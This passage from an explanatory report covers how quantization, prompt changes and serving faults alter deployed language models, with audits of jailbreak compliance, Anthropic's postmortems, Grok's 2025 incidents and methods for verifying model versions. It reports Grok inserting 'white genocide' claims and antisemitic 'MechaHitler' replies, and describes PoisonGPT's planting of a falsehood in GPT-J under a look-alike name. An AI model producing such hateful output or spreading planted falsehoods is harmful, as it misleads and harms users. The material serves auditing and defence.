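| Qwen2.5 3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only the increase for Qwen2.5 and the decrease for Llama were statistically significant. Kaya also labelled a sample of the forced answers by hand and estimated an increase of 19.4 points for Qwen2.5, though with a wide margin of error. The change in Llama was not clearly an improvement, because the compressed model's refusal rate for harmless requests worded like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 points.

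Kaya tested whether any errors of that size would do the same by replacing the rounding errors with random ones of the same size. On average, these had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of every real error pushed the estimates the other way, to −3.0 points for Qwen2.5 and +3.7 for Llama, although neither result was significant by itself. Halving the errors in Llama left its predictions of ordinary text almost unchanged but still lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points.

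The audits may disagree because each compressed version has its own pattern of errors, even when two versions use the same number of bits. In Kadadekar's tests, Llama 3.2 3B refused about 21 percentage points less often after GPTQ, while Kaya's GPTQ version of the same model complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. The two studies used different prompts as well as different versions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it shows that knowing the compression method is little help in predicting whether a model will still refuse harmful requests.

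Compression that keeps higher precision looks safer. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions showed a significant change, and neither did the two models tested with Q4_K_M. But Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M versions after the direct safety checks. Both studies cover small models and rely mainly on AI judges, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies serve from data centres.

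In the 8-bit tests, at most 35% of the answers matched the original model's token for token, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. The verdict changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so a tester who counted only the refusals that had turned into compliance would have reported damage even though the overall rate had hardly moved.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tracks requests that a model normally refuses but complies with when the serving software compresses its cache. The cache stores intermediate results from earlier in a conversation so the model doesn't have to recompute them. A hosting company can compress the cache without changing the stored weights, so a customer who checked only the weight files would see no difference.

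### Effects on reliability

Very low precision can stop a model from finishing its answers. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 2-bit versions, made with GPTQ, of models that write out their reasoning. A model with 8 billion weights got stuck in loops in over 90% of its outputs and answered only 16% to 17% of problems correctly.

The 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model did better. Raising its temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased its accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and reduced the share of outputs with loops from 28.8% to 18.0%. The same change barely helped the smaller model. An operator who compresses a model therefore needs to test it at the temperature customers will get.

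### Routing and numerical faults at Anthropic in 2025

Even at full precision, serving software can make a sound model give bad answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such faults in unusual detail. Anthropic runs its Claude models on several kinds of processor and sends each request to one of many servers.

On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which were set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed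 nothing.

A second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to its TPUs, which are processors made by Google. The software occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. As a simplified example, suppose the best token has a probability of 0.501. The 16-bit format that Anthropic used has no number between 0.500 and about 0.504, so it stores 0.500. If another part of the software keeps only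 tokens with a probability of at least 0.501, it will drop the best one.

Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 after rewriting the code to fix the underlying problem. (The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the date.) Its engineers didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the processor. The bug sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. Whether it appeared depended on the number of requests processed together, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of speed.

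Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and had released changes to small groups first, but it gives several reasons why these checks were not enough. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so its test scores barely changed, and the tests were too noisy to reveal small drops in quality. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

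Afterwards Anthropic developed tests that distinguish working software from broken software more reliably, and added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. These continuous tests address the routing fault most directly, because testing a correctly configured server can't show that customers' requests are going to a different one.

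### Claude Code in spring 2026

About half a year later, Anthropic had to explain another set of faults, this time in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces weeks of complaints to three changes:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
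| Clearing of old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The three changes affected Claude Code and two related products. Customers who connected their own software directly to the model saw no difference, so tests run over that connection would have missed the changes.

Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before answering. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and told users why. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored high effort. Opus 4.7, released later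 that month, had an even higher default.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that internal tests missed all three problems. That isn't quite right for the effort setting, because Anthropic had measured the loss of quality and judged it acceptable. A better test might have given a more accurate estimate, but Anthropic would still have had to decide how much quality to give up for speed.

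The second change was meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it later. The new code was supposed to clear old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If a user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning for that task could disappear. Claude then repeated itself and made odd choices because the conversation no longer contained the reasons for its earlier steps. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, since the servers could no longer reuse their cached work.

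The faulty code had passed reviews by people and software, automated tests, and trial use by Anthropic's staff. It caused trouble only in sessions that had been idle, a case that is easy to leave out of a test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested a public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code and the related code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

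The third change was a new line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write long answers, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. That single test doesn't measure the loss across all programming work, but it showed that the original tests were too narrow.

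Anthropic said it would run broad tests on every affected model for each change to the Claude Code prompt and continue to test the effect of individual lines. It would have more of its staff use the exact version customers have, and give its code-review tool more of the surrounding code. It would also try out any change that might reduce the model's intelligence for longer and release it gradually.

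Some users were not satisfied with the explanation. InfoQ quotes one commenter who suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning mainly to save money, and another who objected to unannounced changes to the system prompt. One user claimed that the instruction to be brief was still there after 20 April. InfoQ treats the success of that user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the improvement doesn't show which line of the prompt caused the problem.

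Anthropic's two postmortems show that ordinary changes to a service can introduce faults that extensive testing misses. Neither reports whether the faults changed how often the company's models refused harmful requests.

### Grok in May 2025: an unauthorised prompt change

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the conversations included questions about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of a streaming service.

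In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or explain how they had avoided the review, so outsiders could not check the account.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. Three months earlier, in February, a prompt change had briefly made Grok ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for that change too, and said it had not been approved.

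### Grok in July 2025: old instructions added by a code update

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated code that prepares the input for Grok. The update unexpectedly added outdated instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and others to match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human.

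xAI said it had tested the instructions separately to find the ones responsible. In its account, they made Grok favour an engaging answer over its usual values and repeat hateful views already present in a conversation. The update was active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company had noticed the bad answers that morning, so even with the monitoring it had promised in May, Grok stayed online for hours after the problem was known.

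Afterwards xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt. *Groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of xAI's full statement, adds that the company simulated the conversations that had triggered the bad answers and introduced further monitoring and checks before release. The copy matches the passages Engadget quotes, but its additional details are less certain.

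xAI insisted that the fault was independent of the language model. Jewish Insider reports that the company's head of legal affairs told members of Congress the same thing. There are reasons to doubt that the added instructions explain everything. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change would not push other companies' models into such behaviour. News From The States quotes a post in which Musk said his team had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. The instructions may well have triggered the outburst, while weak safety training made it possible.

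The incident also had a later effect that required no change to Grok's weights or prompt. In a statement reproduced in another July post by Willison (2025), xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI changed the prompts again and published the details.

### Why the cause matters for the control

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot stops referring questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist, because the line in its system prompt that told it to do so no longer reaches the model. The cause could be any of these:

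| What happened | Would tests before release help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approved removing the line to make answers shorter | Yes, if they include questions about drug interactions | Gradual release and a quick way to restore the line |
| New software cuts off the end of long prompts | Only if they use the real software and a prompt of normal length | Inspecting the text that reaches the model, and testing the live service |
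| An employee deleted the line without permission | No, because the employee skipped the procedure | Limiting who can edit the prompt, and checking the live prompt against the approved one |

The manager's decision resembles Anthropic's instruction to be brief. Code review wouldn't have stopped that change, because the code did what Anthropic intended. The company needed a test that could detect the loss of quality, and someone with the authority to reject the change.

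With the software fault, the approved prompt file would still contain the line missing from the model's input, so publishing the file would falsely reassure users. xAI's response to the May incident has this weakness. Two months later, instructions that other code had added to Grok's input caused its problems.

Preventing unauthorised changes requires tighter access control, because better tests don't stop someone who can skip them. A second person's approval helps only if the software refuses to apply a change without it. xAI already had a review process in May, but at least one person could get around it.

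The pharmacy's customers would see the same bad advice in all three cases. Until the supplier knows the cause, its safest response is to restore a complete configuration it has already tested, including the serving software. Restoring only the approved prompt would not fix a fault in the serving software.

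## Recording and checking which version is running

A supplier needs an exact record of a tested configuration to restore it later and to notice when the live service no longer matches what was approved. Checking is harder for customers who rent a model, because they never see its files. They must either trust the name the supplier gives it or test the service from outside.

### A complete version record

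Suppose the pharmacy's supplier runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Release 15 adds one sentence to the system prompt, telling the chatbot to answer in at most 50 words. The record could look like the invented example below. The short codes are the first characters of hashes, which a program calculates from a file's contents.

| Field | Release 14 | Release 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | PharmacyChat 2 | PharmacyChat 2 |
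| Weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Adapter | 03fa… | 03fa… |
| Tokenizer | b852… | b852… |
| System prompt | a90b… | e417… |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.5 |
| Serving software | Version 3.2 | Version 3.2 |
| Parent model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Training data for the adapter | Conversation set 6 | Conversation set 6 |
| Evaluation results | Report 88 | None yet |
| Approver | Chief pharmacist | None yet |

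An engineer who checked only the name, or even the weights, would conclude that nothing had changed, but the shorter answers might leave out the advice to see a pharmacist. With the full record, the engineer can see that the prompt is different and that report 88 no longer covers what customers get.

The supplier should hash the prompt text that reaches the model, because other code can add to an approved prompt, as happened with Grok in July 2025. If the prompt includes something that changes daily, such as the date, the supplier can hash the template and record separately which program fills in the rest.

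### What a hash and a signature prove

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a number, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash, so files with matching hashes are, for practical purposes, identical. You can't tell from two different hashes how much a file changed, because adding a comma and replacing the weights both produce an unrelated number.

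The person checking also needs a trustworthy hash for comparison. Someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted beside it. A digital signature makes this much harder. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a specification for signing whole models. According to OpenSSF, one signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets together. The procedure works like this:

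1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes the hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest and stores the signature in a separate file next to the model.
4. The recipient's software recomputes the hashes from the files it received and compares them with the manifest.
5. It checks the signature, and checks that the signer is the one the recipient expected.

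Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains how the manifest and signature fit into one file. The manifest becomes a statement in the standard in-toto format, which is placed in a signed envelope inside a "Sigstore bundle". Sigstore is a service that lets developers sign files without managing a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the command for checking a signature. The recipient must name both the identity that supposedly signed the model and the login provider that vouches for that identity. OpenSSF notes that developers can use ordinary key pairs or certificates instead.

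If the hashes don't match in step 4, someone has altered the files since the signing, or a download went wrong. If step 5 fails, the manifest has changed or the signature came from someone else. When both checks pass, the recipient knows these are the files the named party signed. The party may still have signed a model it never tested, or one that answers every harmful request. The checks also don't show that a server has loaded these files or, if the manifest didn't include the system prompt, that the server is using the approved one.

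HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard. But a signature protects only people who check it, and adoption by a catalogue doesn't show how many of its users check signatures.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the security company Mithril Security, demonstrated what can happen without such checks. *PoisonGPT* describes how they used ROME to insert a falsehood into GPT-J, an open model from the research lab EleutherAI, and then uploaded the result to Hugging Face. The edit left the model's other abilities nearly unchanged, so standard benchmarks did not reveal it.

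The altered model falsely credited the first Moon landing to a Soviet cosmonaut. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, it was uploaded under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in the real lab's name. The model's page included a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention the planted falsehood.

Comparing the weights' hash with that of EleutherAI's file would have exposed the change immediately. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed their own model as "EleuterAI", and the signature would have been valid. Checking it would have helped only users who noticed the missing letter or set their software to accept only EleutherAI's identity. The demonstration shows that an altered model can reach a public site and pass ordinary tests, but it does not show how often people are deceived this way.

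### Registries, lineage and component lists

Companies usually keep version records in a model registry, a database that gives each release a number, stores or links to its files, and marks which release is in use. The registry is reliable only if the serving software loads models from it. If an engineer can copy weights directly onto a server, the registry may list release 14 while customers are using a different version.

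A lineage record traces a model back to its parent model and training data. If someone finds that the pharmacy's conversation set 6 contains careless medical advice, the supplier can use lineage records to find every adapter it trained on that set, including those it later merged into other models.

Software can use these records automatically if they follow a common format. ralphbean, a developer writing on GitHub, distinguishes a model's signature from two other documents:

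- A provenance statement describes how someone built the model. SLSA, a framework for securing the production of software, defines a format for it.
- A component list, or bill of materials, names the parts of the model, such as its datasets, foundation model and software dependencies. The main formats are CycloneDX, which has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX, which added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024.

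A developer can sign all of these in the same kind of bundle. ralphbean asks whether the model's signature should also cover the other documents. If it doesn't, someone could leave out an unflattering component list and the model would still pass its signature check, but if it does, the developer has to sign the model again whenever they add a document. Even a properly signed list may be incomplete, since the signature proves only who made the claim.

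### Fixed snapshots and moving names

If the pharmacy rents a model over the internet, it can't compute a hash of the weights, so it can record only the model's name and whatever the provider promises about that name. Some names permanently refer to one set of weights (a snapshot), while the provider switches others to a newer model when it releases one.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that since the Claude 4.6 generation, a name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` has referred to one fixed snapshot, even though it contains no date. For the previous generation, the fixed name is `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, while the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the most recent snapshot of that version. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that such short names typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Because `claude-sonnet-4-5` and `claude-sonnet-4-6` have the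 same format, a customer could easily mistake one kind of name for the other.

A fixed model name does not identify everything that affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic promises not to change the weights under a fixed name, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally causing small differences in behaviour. Two of Anthropic's faults in 2025 were in request routing and token selection, and their effects were not small for the users affected. A customer should therefore record the date of each test along with the model's name.

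Google sorts the names of its Gemini models into four types. A "stable" name refers to a specific model that usually doesn't change, and Google recommends it for most products. Google switches a "latest" name, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, to the new model with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. "Preview" and "experimental" names are for less settled models. A "latest" name can point to a preview model, as `gemini-flash-latest` did from January 2026, according to Google's release notes.

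OpenAI's list of retiring models often pairs an undated name with a dated one, such as `gpt-5` with `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The dated name is better to record. For one speech model, OpenAI lists two dated versions beside the same undated name, so an auditor could not tell from the undated name alone which version a customer had tested.

Customers also now have less control over decoding. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026. Google deprecated the same settings in July. Customers can still record which interface version they used, but only the provider knows which decoding settings it applied.

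### When a provider retires a model

A fixed snapshot lasts only until the provider withdraws it. In late 2026 the three companies' policies differed considerably:

| | Minimum notice | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for general models, three for specialised variants, and possibly only two weeks for previews | The standard service rejects them |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail with an error |
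| Google (Gemini API) | Two weeks for previews, unspecified advance notice for stable models | They fail, or a newer model answers them |

OpenAI may shorten its notice for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the Google-managed version of its service, which have their own. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but customers can't currently use them.

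OpenAI retires fine-tuned models together with their base models. If the pharmacy had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, it would lose the fine-tuned model on 14 January 2027. By then it also couldn't train a replacement through OpenAI's self-service fine-tuning, which stops accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January. OpenAI has also set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its stored, reusable prompts and told customers to move them into their own code, so customers must keep their own prompt history.

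Google's redirection of requests is the riskiest of these practices for a customer that relies on earlier safety tests. In July 2026 Google's documentation used `gemini-3.5-flash` as its example of a stable name. According to its release notes, Google deprecated that model on 8 October and redirected requests under that name to Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the same day it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, and redirected those requests to version 3.8.

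Larger jumps followed, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of Google's announcements. Google announced on 2 November that it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, and warned that some software would need changes. Google's practice varies between services, since Google Cloud's *model versions* says that requests for a retired model typically return an error.

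For the pharmacy's chatbot, an error is safer than a redirection, as long as customers can still reach a pharmacist. An error would interrupt the chatbot, and someone would notice within minutes. After a redirection, the chatbot would keep answering, but with a model whose medical advice the pharmacy has never tested.

### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can also test the service itself. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) is the best-known early attempt. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing from 52% to 10%.

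The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without checking anything. They also noted that the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure to run. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that weren't prime, the drop between versions was from 84% to 51%. The study had found a real change in behaviour, but its original figures greatly overstated the loss of ability.

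Later methods test only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Their usefulness depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real change. The chatbot in the opening example begins with "Yes" in 12% of answers at a temperature of 1 and 27% at a temperature of 2. A tester needs about 105 answers from each setting for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The tester would need about 17,000 from each for the same chance of detecting a change from 12% to 13%.

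*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares whole answers. It turns each answer *x* into a list of features, *φ*(*x*), and measures the squared distance between the average features of the trusted model's answers, *P*, and the service's answers, *Q*:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{P}\,\phi(x) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\phi(x) \,\rVert^2$$

If the only feature is whether an answer begins with "Ask" or "Yes", the distance between the two temperatures is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. The actual test uses features based on how many characters or tokens differ between answers. To judge whether a distance is larger than chance would explain, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart. The study reported a median power of 77.4% with about ten answers per prompt.

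*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a provider replaced a smaller model with a quantized version, a statistical test for substitution detected the change less than 20% of the time. The detection rate was usually close to 5%, the false alarm rate that the researchers allowed. A provider can also hide a substitution by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. The test can find large differences between copies of the same model that run on different serving software. This is a false alarm for someone looking for fraud, but it may be a useful warning for a customer who wants to know whether the tested configuration is still running.

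Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the service each question only once. The tester also runs an authentic copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among the copy's answers. If the models are the same, the answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many questions about a tenth of the answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. A dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise single, ordinary questions as a test. The tester's own machine typically has to generate 100 answers per question, according to *DiFR* (2025). Zhu and colleagues report higher statistical power than earlier tests for the same number of queries, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run the required copy of GPT-6 or Claude.

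A tester can track a service over time without an authentic copy of the model by comparing the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested a single token at a time, along with the probabilities that some services report for it. The study checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. It counted a change only if the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running average, so it probably missed smaller changes.

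All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers call undisclosed changes "pervasive", which seems too strong, since the 37 changes occurred in 29 services, about 15% of those tracked. A sudden shift in probabilities also doesn't show what changed or whether the answers got worse.

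Many services don't report probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without them by searching for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. Suppose both have a score of 2.00, so the service picks each half the time. If an update raises one score to 2.05, that token's share rises only to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99% at a temperature of 0.01, so a few requests are enough to detect the change. The study reports accuracy comparable to methods that use probabilities, at one-thirtieth the cost of the next best method that uses only the text. The method depends on a low temperature, but customers can no longer choose the temperature on the newest Claude models.

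## Testing a changed model against the version it replaces

Release 15 of the pharmacy's chatbot adds only one sentence to the system prompt, so repeating all the safety tests of release 14 looks wasteful. The supplier has to decide which old results it can keep, and how much worse than release 14 a new result can be before the supplier stops the release.

### When old results still count

The usual argument for keeping old results is that similar models carry similar risks. Release 14's risks were found acceptable, and release 15 is similar to release 14, so release 15's risks should be acceptable too.

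Whether close models carry similar risks depends on how the supplier measures closeness. The distance between their weights is a poor measure. Hazra and colleagues found that a single ROME edit can roughly double a model's unethical answers on a topic, and releases 14 and 15 will answer many questions differently even though their weights are identical.

The distance between their answers is a better measure, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. For a given prompt, let *P*(*A*) be the probability that the old version's answer falls in some set of answers *A*, and *Q*(*A*) the same probability for the new version. The total variation distance is the largest difference over all possible sets:

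$$\delta = \max_A\,|P(A) - Q(A)|$$

Dangerous answers are one such set, so the probability of a dangerous answer can't change by more than *δ*. The same limit applies to averages over many prompts.

The guarantee is nearly useless for rare harms, though. Suppose release 14 gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, and the average distance between the releases is only 1%. Release 15 could then give dangerous advice in up to 1.01% of answers, about 100 times as often. Even when the average distance is small, the versions can also differ greatly on particular prompts, and someone trying to get around the safeguards will look for those prompts. The argument from closeness therefore works tolerably well only for common faults, while rare faults take the most work to retest.

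Better evidence can justify repeating only some tests. The supplier might show that a change can affect only certain answers. For example, if it corrects the Tarvanol error with a stored correction outside the weights, it can log when the selector applies the correction, test the selector and the affected answers, and keep the other results. A record of earlier changes of the same kind would also help, if the supplier ran the full set of tests each time and a shorter set would have caught every fault. A test may also not need repeating if the old result was so far inside the limit that even a large deterioration would be acceptable.

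Release 15 meets none of these conditions, because a sentence in the system prompt can affect every answer. Anthropic's first tests missed the loss caused by a similar instruction. The supplier can keep its review of the adapter's training data, because that data hasn't changed, but it should repeat the tests of medical advice and refusals.

### Negative flips

If the supplier compares only average scores, it can miss answers that got worse. A negative flip is a test item that the old version answers correctly and the new version answers wrongly. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is

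$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{negative flips}}{\text{items the old version got right}}$$

Suppose the supplier puts the same 1,000 questions to both releases:

| | Release 15 right | Release 15 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 14 right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Release 14 wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rose from 80% to 82%, but the negative flip rate is 50/800, or 6.25%. If the questions are typical, one in 16 customers who used to get a correct answer would now get a wrong one.

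The gain of two points could also be luck. McNemar's test checks this using only the flips, since a question that both versions get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to decide which is better. If neither version were better, positive and negative flips would be equally likely. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(70-50)^2}{70+50} \approx 3.3$$

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to show a difference at the usual 5% level. With only 30 positive and 10 negative flips, the gain would still be two points, but the statistic would be 10, which is high enough to show an improvement.

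Someone has to read the answers that changed between right and wrong, because even a clear overall improvement wouldn't make the 50 new errors harmless. If most of them are missing warnings about blood pressure medicine, the supplier should stop the release regardless of the average score.

Some flips are only noise. If a chatbot gets each of a set of questions right nine times out of ten, an unchanged copy will get about 10% of its earlier correct answers wrong on a second run. The supplier should therefore run release 14 twice and count the flips between the two runs. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this noise, but the test then no longer uses the temperature customers get.

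### Predicting which answers will flip

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of negative flips. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 29 points in each of the six updates they studied, all of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, but some correct answers became wrong. In one school mathematics problem, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 apiece. The older Qwen model correctly calculated $7,425 a week. The newer one answered $2,925, the result of counting only one weekday's classes.

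Sheng and Lu tested two kinds of signal. The first is the model's confidence, based on the probability it assigns to its own answer. The second is how far the update moved the model's probabilities or internal vectors on a particular question. The second tests the argument from closeness on each question, because if small movements were safe, flips should concentrate where the model moved most.

Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 across the five main updates. Measures of movement added the most on programming and harder maths, though not for every update. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, movement of the internal vectors never scored above 0.59. A developer therefore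 can't assume that an answer is still correct because the model hardly moved on that question.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain the flips either. On multiple-choice questions, they were concentrated among answers the old model had been unsure of. This pattern was weaker on mathematics and weakest on programming, so testing only the old model's borderline answers would miss many flips.

These scores also depend on the tester knowing which questions the old version got right. In a live service, nobody knows this for a new question. Without that knowledge, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro.

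Sheng and Lu nevertheless tried using the signals to send the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one case this caught 40% of the negative flips, but it also lost correct answers the new model would have given. Only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three problems on a test of 164. They also chose the signals after seeing the results. The movement signals require access to both models' internal calculations, which customers of GPT or Claude don't have. For now, these signals can't replace testing a new version before release.

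### When a new model runs an old prompt

A prompt that works well with one version may work badly with the next. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept two prompts fixed and ran them on 23 versions from six lines of models. Each model graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with those of human assessors. With the simpler prompt, UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly, while with EXAM it first rates how well the passage answers a list of questions.

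On one set of queries, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under UMBRELA but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under EXAM. A customer can't tell from a provider's general scores which result to expect, so it has to test the new model with its own prompt.

The table shows how many correct grades were lost with UMBRELA. The last column is calculated from the accuracy of the version being replaced, which differed between the two sets of queries.

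| Change | Correct grades lost, as a share of all items | As a share of items the replaced version got right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | About 5% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% | 28–29% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% | 46–50% |
| Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 | 21.8% | 54–61% |

Yu and colleagues describe their flip rates as shares of the earlier version's correct grades, but the rates fit their accuracy figures only as shares of all items. When both are measured that way, positive flips minus negative flips must equal the change in accuracy. For Llama, 21.8 minus 6.7 is 15.1 points, which is in line with accuracy gains of 13 points on one set and 17 on the other. The correction matters because the share of the earlier version's correct grades that were lost was more than four times the reported 6.7%.

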